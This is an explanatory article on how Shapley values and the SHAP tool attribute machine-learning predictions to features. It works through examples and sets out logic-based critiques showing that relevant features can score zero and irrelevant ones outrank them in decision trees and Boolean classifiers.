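# Do Shapley values answer the right question about a model's prediction?

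## What does a Shapley value compute for a prediction?

A Shapley value is one party's share of a total that several parties produced together. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form groups and every group earns some amount. Machine learning researchers later adopted it to explain predictions. A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to past cases, that turns a list of input features into an output. A bank's model, for instance, may turn an applicant's income and payment history into a credit score. Shapley values split one such output into one number per feature. This kind of explanation is called feature attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known feature attribution software. Developers use it to debug models, and it is also used in high-stakes fields such as medicine.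 Its critics mostly accept the arithmetic but object that the numbers measure something few of their readers want to know. Judging that objection requires knowing exactly what the numbers measure.

### An average over orders

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain Shapley values with the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution is the profit with her minus the profit without her, which depends on who else came in. Her Shapley value is a weighted average of that difference over all the groups she could join.

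In a model, the features play the part of the employees. A coalition is a set of features whose values count as known while the other features count as absent. A value function v gives each coalition S a number v(S). The marginal contribution of feature i to S is the change in that number when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Now line up all d features in some order, add them one at a time, and note the marginal contribution of i when its turn comes. There are d! possible orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and the Shapley value of i is the average over all of them:

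φ_i = (1/d!) × Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over the orders, and S is the set of features ahead of i in each one. Many orders put the same features ahead of i, so textbooks usually group them and sum over coalitions instead, giving each S the weight |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that these weights add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over coalitions. Drawing a coalition from this distribution is the same as picking a size between 0 and d − 1, with all sizes equally likely, and then picking a coalition of that size at random from the features other than i. A feature is therefore as likely to join first, when every other feature is absent, as to join last.

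A model with two yes-or-no features illustrates the averaging. Its output is 1 for applicants who have a steady job and a clean record, meaning no past default, and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that 80% of applicants have a job, half have a clean record, and the two features are independent. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S take the values of one particular applicant, who meets both conditions. The average output is 0.4 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only the job known, 0.8 with only the clean record known, and 1 with both known. The job raises the average by 0.1 if it is added first and 0.2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The clean record raises it by 0.4 or 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0.45. Failing either condition would have made the output 0, but the clean record gets three times the score of the job because it is rarer among applicants.

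Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all the features add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets a score of zero.
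- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score under it is the sum of its scores under those two.

In the example, efficiency holds because 0.15 and 0.45 add up to 0.6, which is 1 minus 0.4. Additivity is the least obvious of the four, since it is hard to say what the sum of two games means. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and dummy).

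The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that leaves the value of every coalition unchanged, but other features can also get zero. A feature can raise the value of some coalitions and lower the value of others so that its effects average out to zero, and it may even be the feature that determines the prediction.

The formula also takes a lot of computation. A model with 30 features has more than a billion coalitions, so in most cases software can only estimate the scores, by sampling coalitions or by exploiting the structure of a particular type of model. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, therefore distinguish the SHAP score, which is the exact Shapley value when v is the model's expected output, from the tool SHAP, which approximates it. This distinction matters for the criticism because better software could fix an estimation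 error but not a flaw in the score itself.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A company can make a profit with only some of its employees at work, but most models have no output for a partial input. To compute Shapley values, one must therefore first decide what the model's output would be without a feature such as income. The uniqueness theorem doesn't help with that decision, because it guarantees one set of scores for each value function, and there are many value functions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this often the most consequential modelling choice in attribution by Shapley values. Three value functions are common. Below, f is the model, x is the input being explained, and x_S denotes the values of x for the features in S.

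The simplest takes the values of the absent features from a single other input x′, the baseline:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

The baseline might be a row of zeros or an average case, and the choice can change the scores a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender as a feature, scored against a baseline of all zeros. For the same person and an equivalent model, gender gets a score of 0 under one coding of the two genders and −10 under the reverse coding, because zero stands for a different gender in each.

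The interventional value function replaces the single baseline with a whole reference distribution, often the training data. It draws the absent features from that distribution without regard to the known ones and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here X is a random input from the reference distribution and E is the expected value. The resulting scores equal the single-baseline scores averaged over this distribution.

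The conditional value function also averages, but only over inputs that agree with x on the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) with a single baseline x′, and to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, with either of the two averages.

When the features are independent, knowing some of them carries no information about the rest, and the interventional and conditional scores coincide. When the features are correlated, the scores can differ even for trivial models. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. For the input (1, 1), the coalition values and scores are these, with a baseline of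 (0, 0) for comparison:

| | Single baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with no features | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value with the first only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with the second only | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Value with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the first feature | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Score of the second feature | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Under the conditional value function, half of the credit goes to the second feature, which the model does not use. This breaks no axiom. The dummy axiom requires a zero only for features that never change v, and the second feature does change v because anyone who learns it can infer the first. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) states a different dummy axiom, which requires a zero for any feature that the model does not use. The single-baseline and interventional scores satisfy this axiom, but the conditional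 scores do not. The meaning of a zero therefore depends on the value function, as *Null importance* (2026) argues in general terms.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues report a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional scores give body mass index high importance anyway, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a protected trait through a proxy may want this behaviour, but a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses does not.

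Each average also has a practical weakness. Conditional scores need the distribution of the absent features given every possible set of known ones, which is hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging over matching rows of the training data can give all features equal scores whatever the model does. This happens when every value in x occurs only once in the data, because the first feature to join then singles out x and receives the entire difference. Interventional scores avoid this problem but require evaluating the model on inputs that could never occur. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a third feature is the product of the first two. Holding two of them fixed and drawing the other at random produces combinations that break this rule, and the model learned nothing about such combinations in training.

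Whitehouse and colleagues report that the most widely used open-source packages now use the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores in 2017 with the conditional value function, then approximated it by assuming independence, which in effect yields interventional scores. Janzing and colleagues argued that this approximation is the right definition, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of how the features are related in the outside world, and one tests a cause by setting it. When features are correlated, current software therefore generally computes a different quantity from the one Lundberg and Lee defined.

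### A linear model, with numbers

For a linear model none of this machinery is hard to follow. Let

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

with independent features. The expected output, given the features in S, has β_j x_j for every feature j in S and β_j E[X_j] for every feature outside it. When feature i joins, exactly one term changes: β_i x_i takes the place of β_i E[X_i]. The marginal contribution is therefore

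β_i(x_i − E[X_i])

and S does not appear in it. Every order gives the same number, so the average over orders is that number too. The score is the feature's coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. (The interventional version gives this result even when the features are correlated. The conditional version does not, because then each known feature shifts the expected values of the absent ones.)

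Suppose that a bank computes a credit score as 500, plus 2 for each thousand of yearly income, minus 30 for each missed payment, plus 4 for each year at the current address. The average applicant has an income of 55 thousand, one missed payment and five years at the address, so the average score is 600. One applicant has an income of 40 thousand, three missed payments and five years at the address, and her score is 510. Her Shapley values are:

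- income: 2 × (40 − 55) = −30
- missed payments: −30 × (3 − 1) = −60
- years at the address: 4 × (5 − 5) = 0

The Shapley values add up to −90, the change from 600 to 510. Length of residence gets zero because this applicant is exactly average in that respect, so replacing the mean with her own value doesn't change the prediction. The model does use the feature, and another applicant could gain or lose points by it, but in the language of the axioms it is a dummy in her game.

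The scores also depend on the reference distribution, so they can change even when the applicant and the model stay the same. If the bank compares her only with approved applicants, who average an income of 70 thousand, no missed payments and five years at their address, her income gets a score of −60 and her missed payments get −90.

Something similar holds for any additive model, which is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a feature's score in such a model is its own function's value minus that function's average, so it doesn't depend on any other feature. In other models, the order in which features join can matter, as it did with the job and the clean record, and a single score then averages marginal contributions that may differ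 widely.

### The question behind the number

A SHAP score measures how much the model's expected output changes when someone learns a feature's value, averaged over all the orders in which they might learn the features. "Learning" best fits the conditional version. For the interventional version, "setting this input to its actual value" is closer, since the other inputs then stay as they were.

Shapley values account for a movement in the model's output, but a decision often depends on a further step, such as applying a cut-off. If the bank refuses everyone with a credit score below 520, the applicant's 510 leads to a refusal, but the calculation of her Shapley values doesn't use the cut-off. They would be the same if the cut-off were 450 and the bank had approved her. The movement starts from the average output over some population, which may not match the output for any actual case. In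 the two-feature model above, no applicant could receive an output of 0.4.

This quantity is useful for some purposes, but the people who receive it often have other questions. The refused applicant may want to know which of her feature values were enough to guarantee a refusal, whatever the others had been. Létoffé and colleagues treat this as the proper sense of "Why?" and answer it with logic instead of averages. She may ask why the bank refused her rather than approved her, and Kumar and colleagues cite social science research according to which people explain events mainly through such contrasts. Or she may ask what to change, like the loan applicant in Günther and colleagues' example who wonders whether earning more would be enough. The bank's own data scientists may ask which features the model needs, and whether dropping a column from the data would reduce its accuracy. A judge deciding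 whether the bank treated her unlawfully may ask what caused the refusal.

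## Can the feature that decides a prediction get a score of zero?

A feature that determines a prediction on its own can have a SHAP score of exactly zero, even in a model with only two features. Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé, who work on logic-based explanation, have published examples since 2023. In the same models, a feature that makes no difference to the prediction gets a nonzero score. They compute the scores exactly, so these results are not caused by estimation error. *The Explanation Game* (2025) concludes that the values the SHAP tool approximates can themselves be misleading.

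The critics' argument depends on what it means for a feature to "settle" a prediction or "make no difference" to it, and they take both definitions from logic.

### What guarantees a prediction

Let x be the input being explained and z any other possible input to the model f. A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction if the following holds:

for every z: if z_S = x_S, then f(z) = f(x)

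A set S of features is sufficient if holding them at their actual values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the small sufficient sets are the interesting ones. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

A formal contrastive explanation concerns change instead. A set T can change the prediction if

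there is a z with z_rest = x_rest and f(z) ≠ f(x)

where "rest" stands for the features outside T. A formal contrastive explanation is a set of this kind that would lose the power to change the prediction if it lost any member. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, treat the first type as an answer to "Why?" and the second as an answer to "Why not some other prediction?"

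The earlier model outputs 1 only for applicants with both a steady job and a clean record. For an applicant with both, neither feature alone guarantees a 1, so the only abductive explanation is {job, record}. Changing either feature changes the output, so there are two formal contrastive explanations, {job} and {record}. For an applicant with neither, lacking either one guarantees a 0, so {job} and {record} are the abductive explanations. The output changes only if both features change, so the only formal contrastive explanation is {job, record}.

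This exchange is an example of a general duality. If fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and altering only those in T can change it, then S and T must have a feature in common. Otherwise, one could change the prediction by altering T while S stayed fixed, which contradicts the guarantee. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would break this property. The abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its formal contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Marques-Silva and Huang trace this result to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

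For a small model, one can find all the explanations by checking every set of features. Marques-Silva and Huang do this for a decision tree with four yes-or-no features and the input (0, 0, 0, 0), which the tree assigns to class 0. Holding features 2 and 3 at 0 leaves four possible inputs, one of which has class 1, so {2, 3} is not sufficient. Holding feature 4 at 0 as well leaves two inputs, both in class 0, so {2, 3, 4} is sufficient. Checking all sixteen sets shows that {2, 3, 4} is the only abductive explanation and that {2}, {3} and {4} are the formal contrastive explanations, as the duality requires. For larger models, researchers use automated reasoning programs or algorithms made for one type of model.

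A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. By the duality, exactly the same features occur in the formal contrastive explanations, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, also appeal to Occam's razor. Any sufficient set that contains an irrelevant feature also contains a smaller sufficient set without it, so there is no reason to cite the feature.

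Relevance belongs to a single prediction, and a feature that is irrelevant for one input can be relevant for the next. It also takes no account of probability. One possible input with a different output is enough to show that a set is not sufficient, however rare that input may be. (Whether such a strict test is a fair one for an average is a separate dispute.)

### A tree with two features

The simplest counterexample comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. It is a regression tree, a model that reaches a numerical output through a series of tests on the features. Both features are 0 or 1:

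| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. Holding x₁ at 1 guarantees that output, but if only x₂ is held at 1, the output could also be 3/2. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1}, which is also the only formal contrastive explanation. Feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

For the SHAP scores, suppose that all four inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, so the conditional and interventional scores coincide. The expected output is 3/4 with neither feature known, 1 with only the first known, 5/4 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. Each feature joins first in one order and second in the other:

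- feature 1: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0
- feature 2: ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4 + 0 = 1/4

Whenever feature 1 joins, it brings the expected output to 1. This is a rise of 1/4 if it joins first and a fall of 1/4 if it joins second, so its score is zero. Feature 2 contributes only when it joins first, because the average then still includes inputs with x₁ = 0, where the output is −1/2 or 3/2 depending on x₂. Its whole score therefore comes from inputs that differ from (1, 1) in feature 1, the feature that fixed the output at (1, 1).

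The cancellation is easier to see one baseline at a time, since interventional scores are an average of single-baseline scores:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Feature 1 accounts for the entire difference in output when the input is compared with (0, 1), and for a third of the difference, in the opposite direction, when it is compared with (0, 0). These effects cancel in the average, so feature 1 gets a score of zero, and a reader who sees only that score cannot tell it from a feature the model doesn't use.

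These scores are consistent with the Shapley axioms. They add up to 1/4, as efficiency requires, and feature 2 is not a dummy, because adding it to the empty coalition raises the value from 3/4 to 5/4. Feature 1 is not a dummy either, although its score is zero. Létoffé and colleagues attribute to Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to predictions in 2010, the view that a zero score means a feature has no importance. The tree refutes that view, but it refutes the scores themselves only if they were supposed to track relevance.

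### The fewest changes that alter a prediction

Critics also defend relevance as the yardstick by linking it to adversarial examples, which are inputs close to a given one that get a different prediction. Researchers use them to test how brittle a model is. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, measure closeness by the number of features that differ. They prove that if an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, another one leaves that feature alone and changes only some of the other features that the first one changed. An adversarial example with the fewest possible changes therefore never changes an irrelevant feature. Conversely, every relevant feature is changed in some adversarial example that has no superfluous changes.

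In the two-feature tree, the closest input with a different output is (0, 1), which differs from (1, 1) only in x₁. The input (0, 0) also has a different output, but the change to x₂ is unnecessary. Someone who relied on the SHAP scores would change x₂ first, and the output would stay at 1.

The theorem gives relevance a practical meaning, but it is not independent evidence for the concept. If an adversarial example has no superfluous changes, the changed features form a formal contrastive explanation by definition, and the theorem then follows from the duality. The result also depends on measuring distance by the number of changed features. Huang and Marques-Silva assume features with discrete values, such as yes or no, and note that real-valued features might call for other distances.

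### How special are the numbers?

An exact zero looks like a product of careful tuning, and in one sense it is. Huang and Marques-Silva give the general form of the example. Let the output be a whenever x₁ = 1, b for the input (0, 1) and c for (0, 0), with a different from both b and c. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 is again the only relevant feature, and the scores are

- feature 1: a/2 − 3b/8 − c/8
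- feature 2: (b − c)/8

Feature 1 gets a score of zero whenever a = 3b/4 + c/4. This equation has infinitely many solutions, including a = 3, b = 4 and c = 0. But a slight change to any one of the three outputs makes the score nonzero, and a change in the reference distribution can too. If x₂ = 1 in 60% of inputs instead of half, the scores in the original tree become −0.05 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 2.

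If relevance is the standard, the wrong ranking is much less sensitive to such changes than the exact zero. When b is larger than c, the two formulas give the irrelevant feature the larger score in absolute value whenever a lies between (b + c)/2 and b. In the original tree that range runs from 1/2 to 3/2, and the actual output of 1, which gives the exact zero, is its midpoint.

The error can also be arbitrarily large. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) set the outputs for (0, 0) and (0, 1) to 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α and keep the other two at 1. For any nonzero α, feature 1 then scores 0 and feature 2 scores α. The original tree has α = 1/4.

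### Classifiers

A classifier with three features shows the same effect with more coalitions. It first appeared in the revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2024. Létoffé and colleagues list its coalition values. Features 1 and 2 are 0 or 1, feature 3 is 0, 1 or 2, and the classes are 0, 1, 4 and 7. Every input with x₁ = 1 belongs to class 1. The six inputs with x₁ = 0 belong to class 0, except for one in class 4 and one in class 7, and x₃ is 0 or 1 in both exceptions.

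For the input (1, 1, 2), which has class 1, only feature 1 is relevant. Its marginal contributions, with their weights, are these:

| Coalition that feature 1 joins | Value before | Value after | Weight | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17/12 | 1 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| {2} | 5/3 | 1 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| {3} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 3/36 |
| {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 6/36 |

They add up to 0. Feature 2 scores 1/12, and feature 3 scores −1/2, the largest of the three in absolute value. Feature 3's score comes from classes 4 and 7. Learning that x₃ = 2 rules out both, which lowers the expected output from 17/12 to 1/2. But for this input, knowing x₁ alone already rules out both classes.

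One objection is that the class numbers 4 and 7 may be only names, in which case averaging them is meaningless. If class 7 were renamed 70, the scores would change even though the classifier still sorted every input the same way. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge this objection in their 2024 paper on Lipschitz continuity and respond with Boolean classifiers, in which every feature and the output are 0 or 1. The expected output is then the share of inputs that get a 1.

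The smallest Boolean function in which a relevant feature scores zero is a switch, from Huang and Marques-Silva. The output equals x₁ if x₃ = 0 and x₂ if x₃ = 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. All three features are therefore relevant, but their scores are 1/8, 3/8 and 0. If only x₁ is known, learning that x₃ = 1 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, because the output no longer depends on x₁. If only x₂ is known, learning that x₃ = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. These two changes cancel, and the expected output doesn't change if neither or both of the other features are known, so x₃ scores 0.

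The construction extends to any odd number of features from three up. It combines a Boolean function, a copy of that function on new features, and a switch feature that selects which of the two gives the output. If the input has the same values in both copies and the output is 1, every coalition without the switch has a mirror image of the same size. The switch's contributions to the two are opposite, so they cancel and the switch scores zero. Other constructions in the same paper give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, for any even number of features from four up.

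Another construction gives an irrelevant feature the largest score. Its smallest version has four features and outputs 1 when x₄ = 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), x₄ is irrelevant because the first three features are all 1, which makes the output 0 whatever x₄ is. Yet x₄ scores 0.17, while the other three score about −0.12 each.

The NeurIPS conference, which had published Lundberg and Lee's paper, rejected this one in 2023. The authors disclose the rejection and recommend reading the public reviews.

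Huang and Marques-Silva prove that there is no limit to the number of such functions, but they could still be rare. For functions where a relevant feature gets a score of zero, their lower bound is 2^(2^((n−1)/2)) − 2, where n is the number of features. With five features, that guarantees at least 14 functions out of about 4.3 billion. They call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be far higher, but the proofs don't show how often a trained model behaves this way.

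The Boolean cases are milder than the two-feature tree in one respect, because the switch that scores zero is relevant but does not guarantee the prediction by itself. In a Boolean classifier, a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself can never score zero. If it guarantees an output of 1, the expected output becomes 1 whenever the feature joins. The expected output cannot be higher than 1, so none of the feature's contributions is negative, and its contribution when it joins first is positive. By the same reasoning, a feature that guarantees an output of 0 gets a negative score. The contributions of a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself can cancel only if the model has outputs both above and below the one being explained, as a regression model usually does.

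### Continuous outputs and the threshold δ

All the models so far have only a few possible outputs. When outputs vary continuously, the logical definitions need an adjustment, because almost any change to any feature the model uses would alter the output a little. The critics therefore treat two outputs as the same prediction if they differ by no more than a threshold δ:

|f(z) − f(x)| ≤ δ

This condition replaces f(z) = f(x) in the definition of a sufficient set, and its negation replaces f(z) ≠ f(x) in the definition of a set that can change the prediction. The duality between the two types of explanation still holds.

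The first continuous example from Létoffé and colleagues has two features that range from −1/2 to 3/2. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2. If x₁ is less than 1/2, the output is x₂ − 2 when x₂ is less than 1/2 and x₂ + 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and the coalition values are 1/2 for the empty set, 1 for {1}, 3/2 for {2} and 1 for {1, 2}. Feature 1 therefore scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/2. With δ below 1/4, as the paper suggests, {1} is the only abductive explanation.

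Whether feature 2 is relevant depends on δ. If x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ varies, the output ranges from 1/2 to 2, so it is never more than 1 away from the original. For any δ below 1, feature 2 is irrelevant. For δ from 1 up to 3.5, holding x₂ alone is also sufficient, so both features are relevant. At 3.5 or more, every possible output counts as the same prediction and neither feature is relevant. The SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2 at every δ, because their calculation doesn't use δ. For a regression model, then, the objection that SHAP gives credit to an irrelevant feature depends on how large a change is taken to matter. The objection that feature 1 deserved more than zero is less sensitive to that choice, since it holds for every δ below 3.5.

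This model has a sudden jump at x₁ = 1/2, which leaves room for the reply that well-behaved models are safe. The critics' next example is Lipschitz continuous. That means there is a constant C such that the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than C times the distance between the inputs. The condition excludes jumps and limits how steep the model can be, and researchers impose it to make models more robust against adversarial examples. Both features now range from 0 to 2. For a positive parameter α, the model can be written as

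f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + α(x₁ − 1)g

where the factor g depends on the region:

| | x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 0 | 28(x₂ − 1) |
| x₁ ≥ 1 | 4 | 4(2 − x₂) |

The model is continuous across its pieces. At x₁ = 1 the second term vanishes, so the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, and for a small δ the only abductive explanation of the input (1, 1) is again {1}. The coalition values are 1 − α, 1, 1 + α and 1, so feature 1 gets a score of 0 and feature 2 gets α. Feature 2's score is α because the model's output drops steeply where x₁ is low and x₂ is high. That region pulls the overall average below 1, and fixing x₂ = 1 excludes it.

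Lipschitz continuity limits the size of the error in this family. The slope in the direction of x₁ reaches 1 + 28α, so a larger score for the irrelevant feature requires a steeper model. But the condition alone does not prevent the error, because the model is Lipschitz continuous, with some constant C, for every α.

The model still has a crease along the lines where its pieces meet. Létoffé and colleagues sketch a way to smooth it out but don't write down the resulting function. In narrow strips around the creases, they replace the model with polynomials that match its values, and as many of its derivatives as desired, at the edges of the strips. They can choose these polynomials so that the averages stay the same. The scores depend only on those averages, so the smooth version also gives 0 to the feature that fixes the output and α to the other.

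## How often do the scores and the logic disagree?

Constructed examples show that SHAP scores can contradict the logic, but not how often they do. Huang and Marques-Silva published the first counts in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and added more models later that year. Across thirteen models built from data, at least one irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one for 3% to 59% of the inputs they checked, depending on the model. They computed the scores exactly, which limited them to small models.

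### All Boolean functions of four features

Four yes-or-no features allow 16 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 Boolean functions of four features. Huang and Marques-Silva went through all of them, and through all 16 inputs of each, which makes 1,048,576 predictions. They treated all inputs as equally likely when they computed the scores. They looked for four kinds of disagreement between the scores and the features' relevance:

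| Disagreement | Functions with at least one case | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, in absolute value, than a relevant one | 61.7% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 43,008 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero and an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% | 5,728 |

The first kind occurs in almost every function, but it can be harmless. For example, suppose a switch outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), it outputs x₂, which is 0, and x₃ is irrelevant. But x₃ still gets a score of 1/8, because someone who doesn't yet know x₁ would expect a higher output on learning that x₃ = 1. The scores of x₁ and x₂ are −1/4 and −3/8, so the irrelevant feature has the smallest score in absolute value. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that a nonzero score for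 an irrelevant feature could be acceptable if it were always the smallest.

The second kind, an inversion, is more serious because it puts features in the wrong order. The 61.7% figure includes every function that has an inversion for at least one of its 16 inputs. Only about 10% of all predictions have an inversion, and an affected function has them for 2.6 of its 16 inputs on average. At most 4% of predictions have a relevant feature with a score of zero.

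In more than 1,500 predictions, every irrelevant feature outscores every relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva's example is essentially the four-feature construction from the previous section with the outputs 0 and 1 swapped, which reverses the sign of every score.

These percentages count every function equally, though most of the 65,536 functions follow no pattern that a model would learn from real data. They also cover only functions of four features. In their follow-up paper, Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that, based on the enumeration alone, the problem might occur only in very small functions, or in a negligible share of larger ones. They prove that functions with the problem exist for larger numbers of features, but the proofs don't show whether the share is more than negligible.

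### Thirteen models built from data

For a more realistic test, Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes-or-no features and checked every possible input. The last column below gives the share of inputs for which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one and ranks in the top two (for models with six features) or the top three (for the others).

| Dataset | Features | Inputs | Inputs with an inversion | Irrelevant feature near the top |
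|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% |
| threeOf9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mofn_3_7_10 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% |

In total, 995 of the 3,200 inputs (31%) have an inversion. Inversions would mislead someone who reads only the top of the list much more in some models than in others. The mux6 model has the highest share of inversions, but its top two features are always relevant. In the xd6 model, at least two of the top three features are irrelevant for a quarter of the inputs. No relevant feature scores exactly zero in any of the six models.

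These datasets are artificial test problems. In a September 2023 report, Huang and Marques-Silva examined two decision trees that other researchers had published. One, adapted from a 2020 paper by Viviane Lelis and colleagues, diagnoses meningitis from nine features. It has inversions for 151 of its 768 possible inputs (19.7%). The other, from Zhi-Hua Zhou's textbook *Machine Learning*, classifies fruit as ripe or unripe from six features such as colour and texture. It has inversions for 82 of its 486 possible inputs (about 17%).

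The same report covers five decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that different branches can lead to the same later test. Huang and Marques-Silva built them from public datasets and checked 200 randomly chosen cases for each, or all 66 for the smallest dataset. Depending on the diagram, 11.5% to 33.3% of the cases had an inversion.

### A patient without petechiae

One input to the meningitis tree describes a male patient over five years old, from a rural zone, who has a headache and is in a coma. He has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin), stiff neck, vomiting or seizures. The tree assigns him to class 1, a positive diagnosis. There are two abductive explanations, {1, 5} and {1, 4}. Being over five and living in a rural zone guarantees class 1, and so does being over five and not vomiting. The scores are these:

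| Feature | Patient's value | Relevant? | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age | over 5 | yes | 0.3572 |
| 2. Petechiae | no | no | −0.1428 |
| 3. Neck stiffness | no | no | −0.0178 |
| 4. Vomiting | no | yes | 0.0449 |
| 5. Zone | rural | yes | 0.0449 |
| 6. Seizures | no | no | −0.0029 |
| 7. Headache | yes | no | −0.0020 |
| 8. Coma | yes | no | 0.0005 |
| 9. Gender | male | no | 0.0005 |

(Huang and Marques-Silva's comment on this patient names neck stiffness as relevant, but it is in neither of the explanations they list.)

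Age has the largest score and is in both explanations, so the two methods agree on the most important feature. The inversion comes from petechiae, which are irrelevant but have a score three times as large as those for vomiting and zone.

The minus sign helps explain this. The tree assigns every patient with petechiae to class 1. Its average output is about 0.72 over all inputs and 0.43 over those without petechiae. Learning that this patient has none therefore makes class 1 less likely, unless the features already known guarantee it, so the score is negative. For the same reason, the absence of petechiae cannot be part of an abductive explanation. Any set of features that guarantees class 1 for patients without petechiae also guarantees it for patients with them, so petechiae can always be dropped.

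A doctor might well want to know that the absence of petechiae counted against the diagnosis. The score reflects this, but the logical explanations leave it out. Huang and Marques-Silva treat the result as an inversion because they compare the scores' absolute values, which ranks evidence against the prediction together with evidence for it. The first paper seems to contain another such case. For one input to the xd6 model, the output is 0, and the only two features with the value 1 are irrelevant but outrank six of the seven relevant ones. The published counts do not separate such cases from those in which an irrelevant feature appears to support the prediction.

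The counts also ignore how large an inversion is. Huang and Marques-Silva found two inputs to the meningitis tree for which a relevant feature scores exactly zero. These two patients differ only in gender and in whether they are in a coma, and both have the same four abductive explanations: {petechiae}, {age, vomiting}, {age, neck stiffness} and {age, zone, seizures, headache}. Zone is relevant because it appears in the last of these, but its score is 0. Coma and gender are irrelevant, and their scores are 0.0003 and 0.0004 in absolute value. That is enough for an inversion, although both numbers are negligible next to the 0.1373 for petechiae. Each of these patients counts as much in the total of 151 as the one whose petechiae scored −0.1428.

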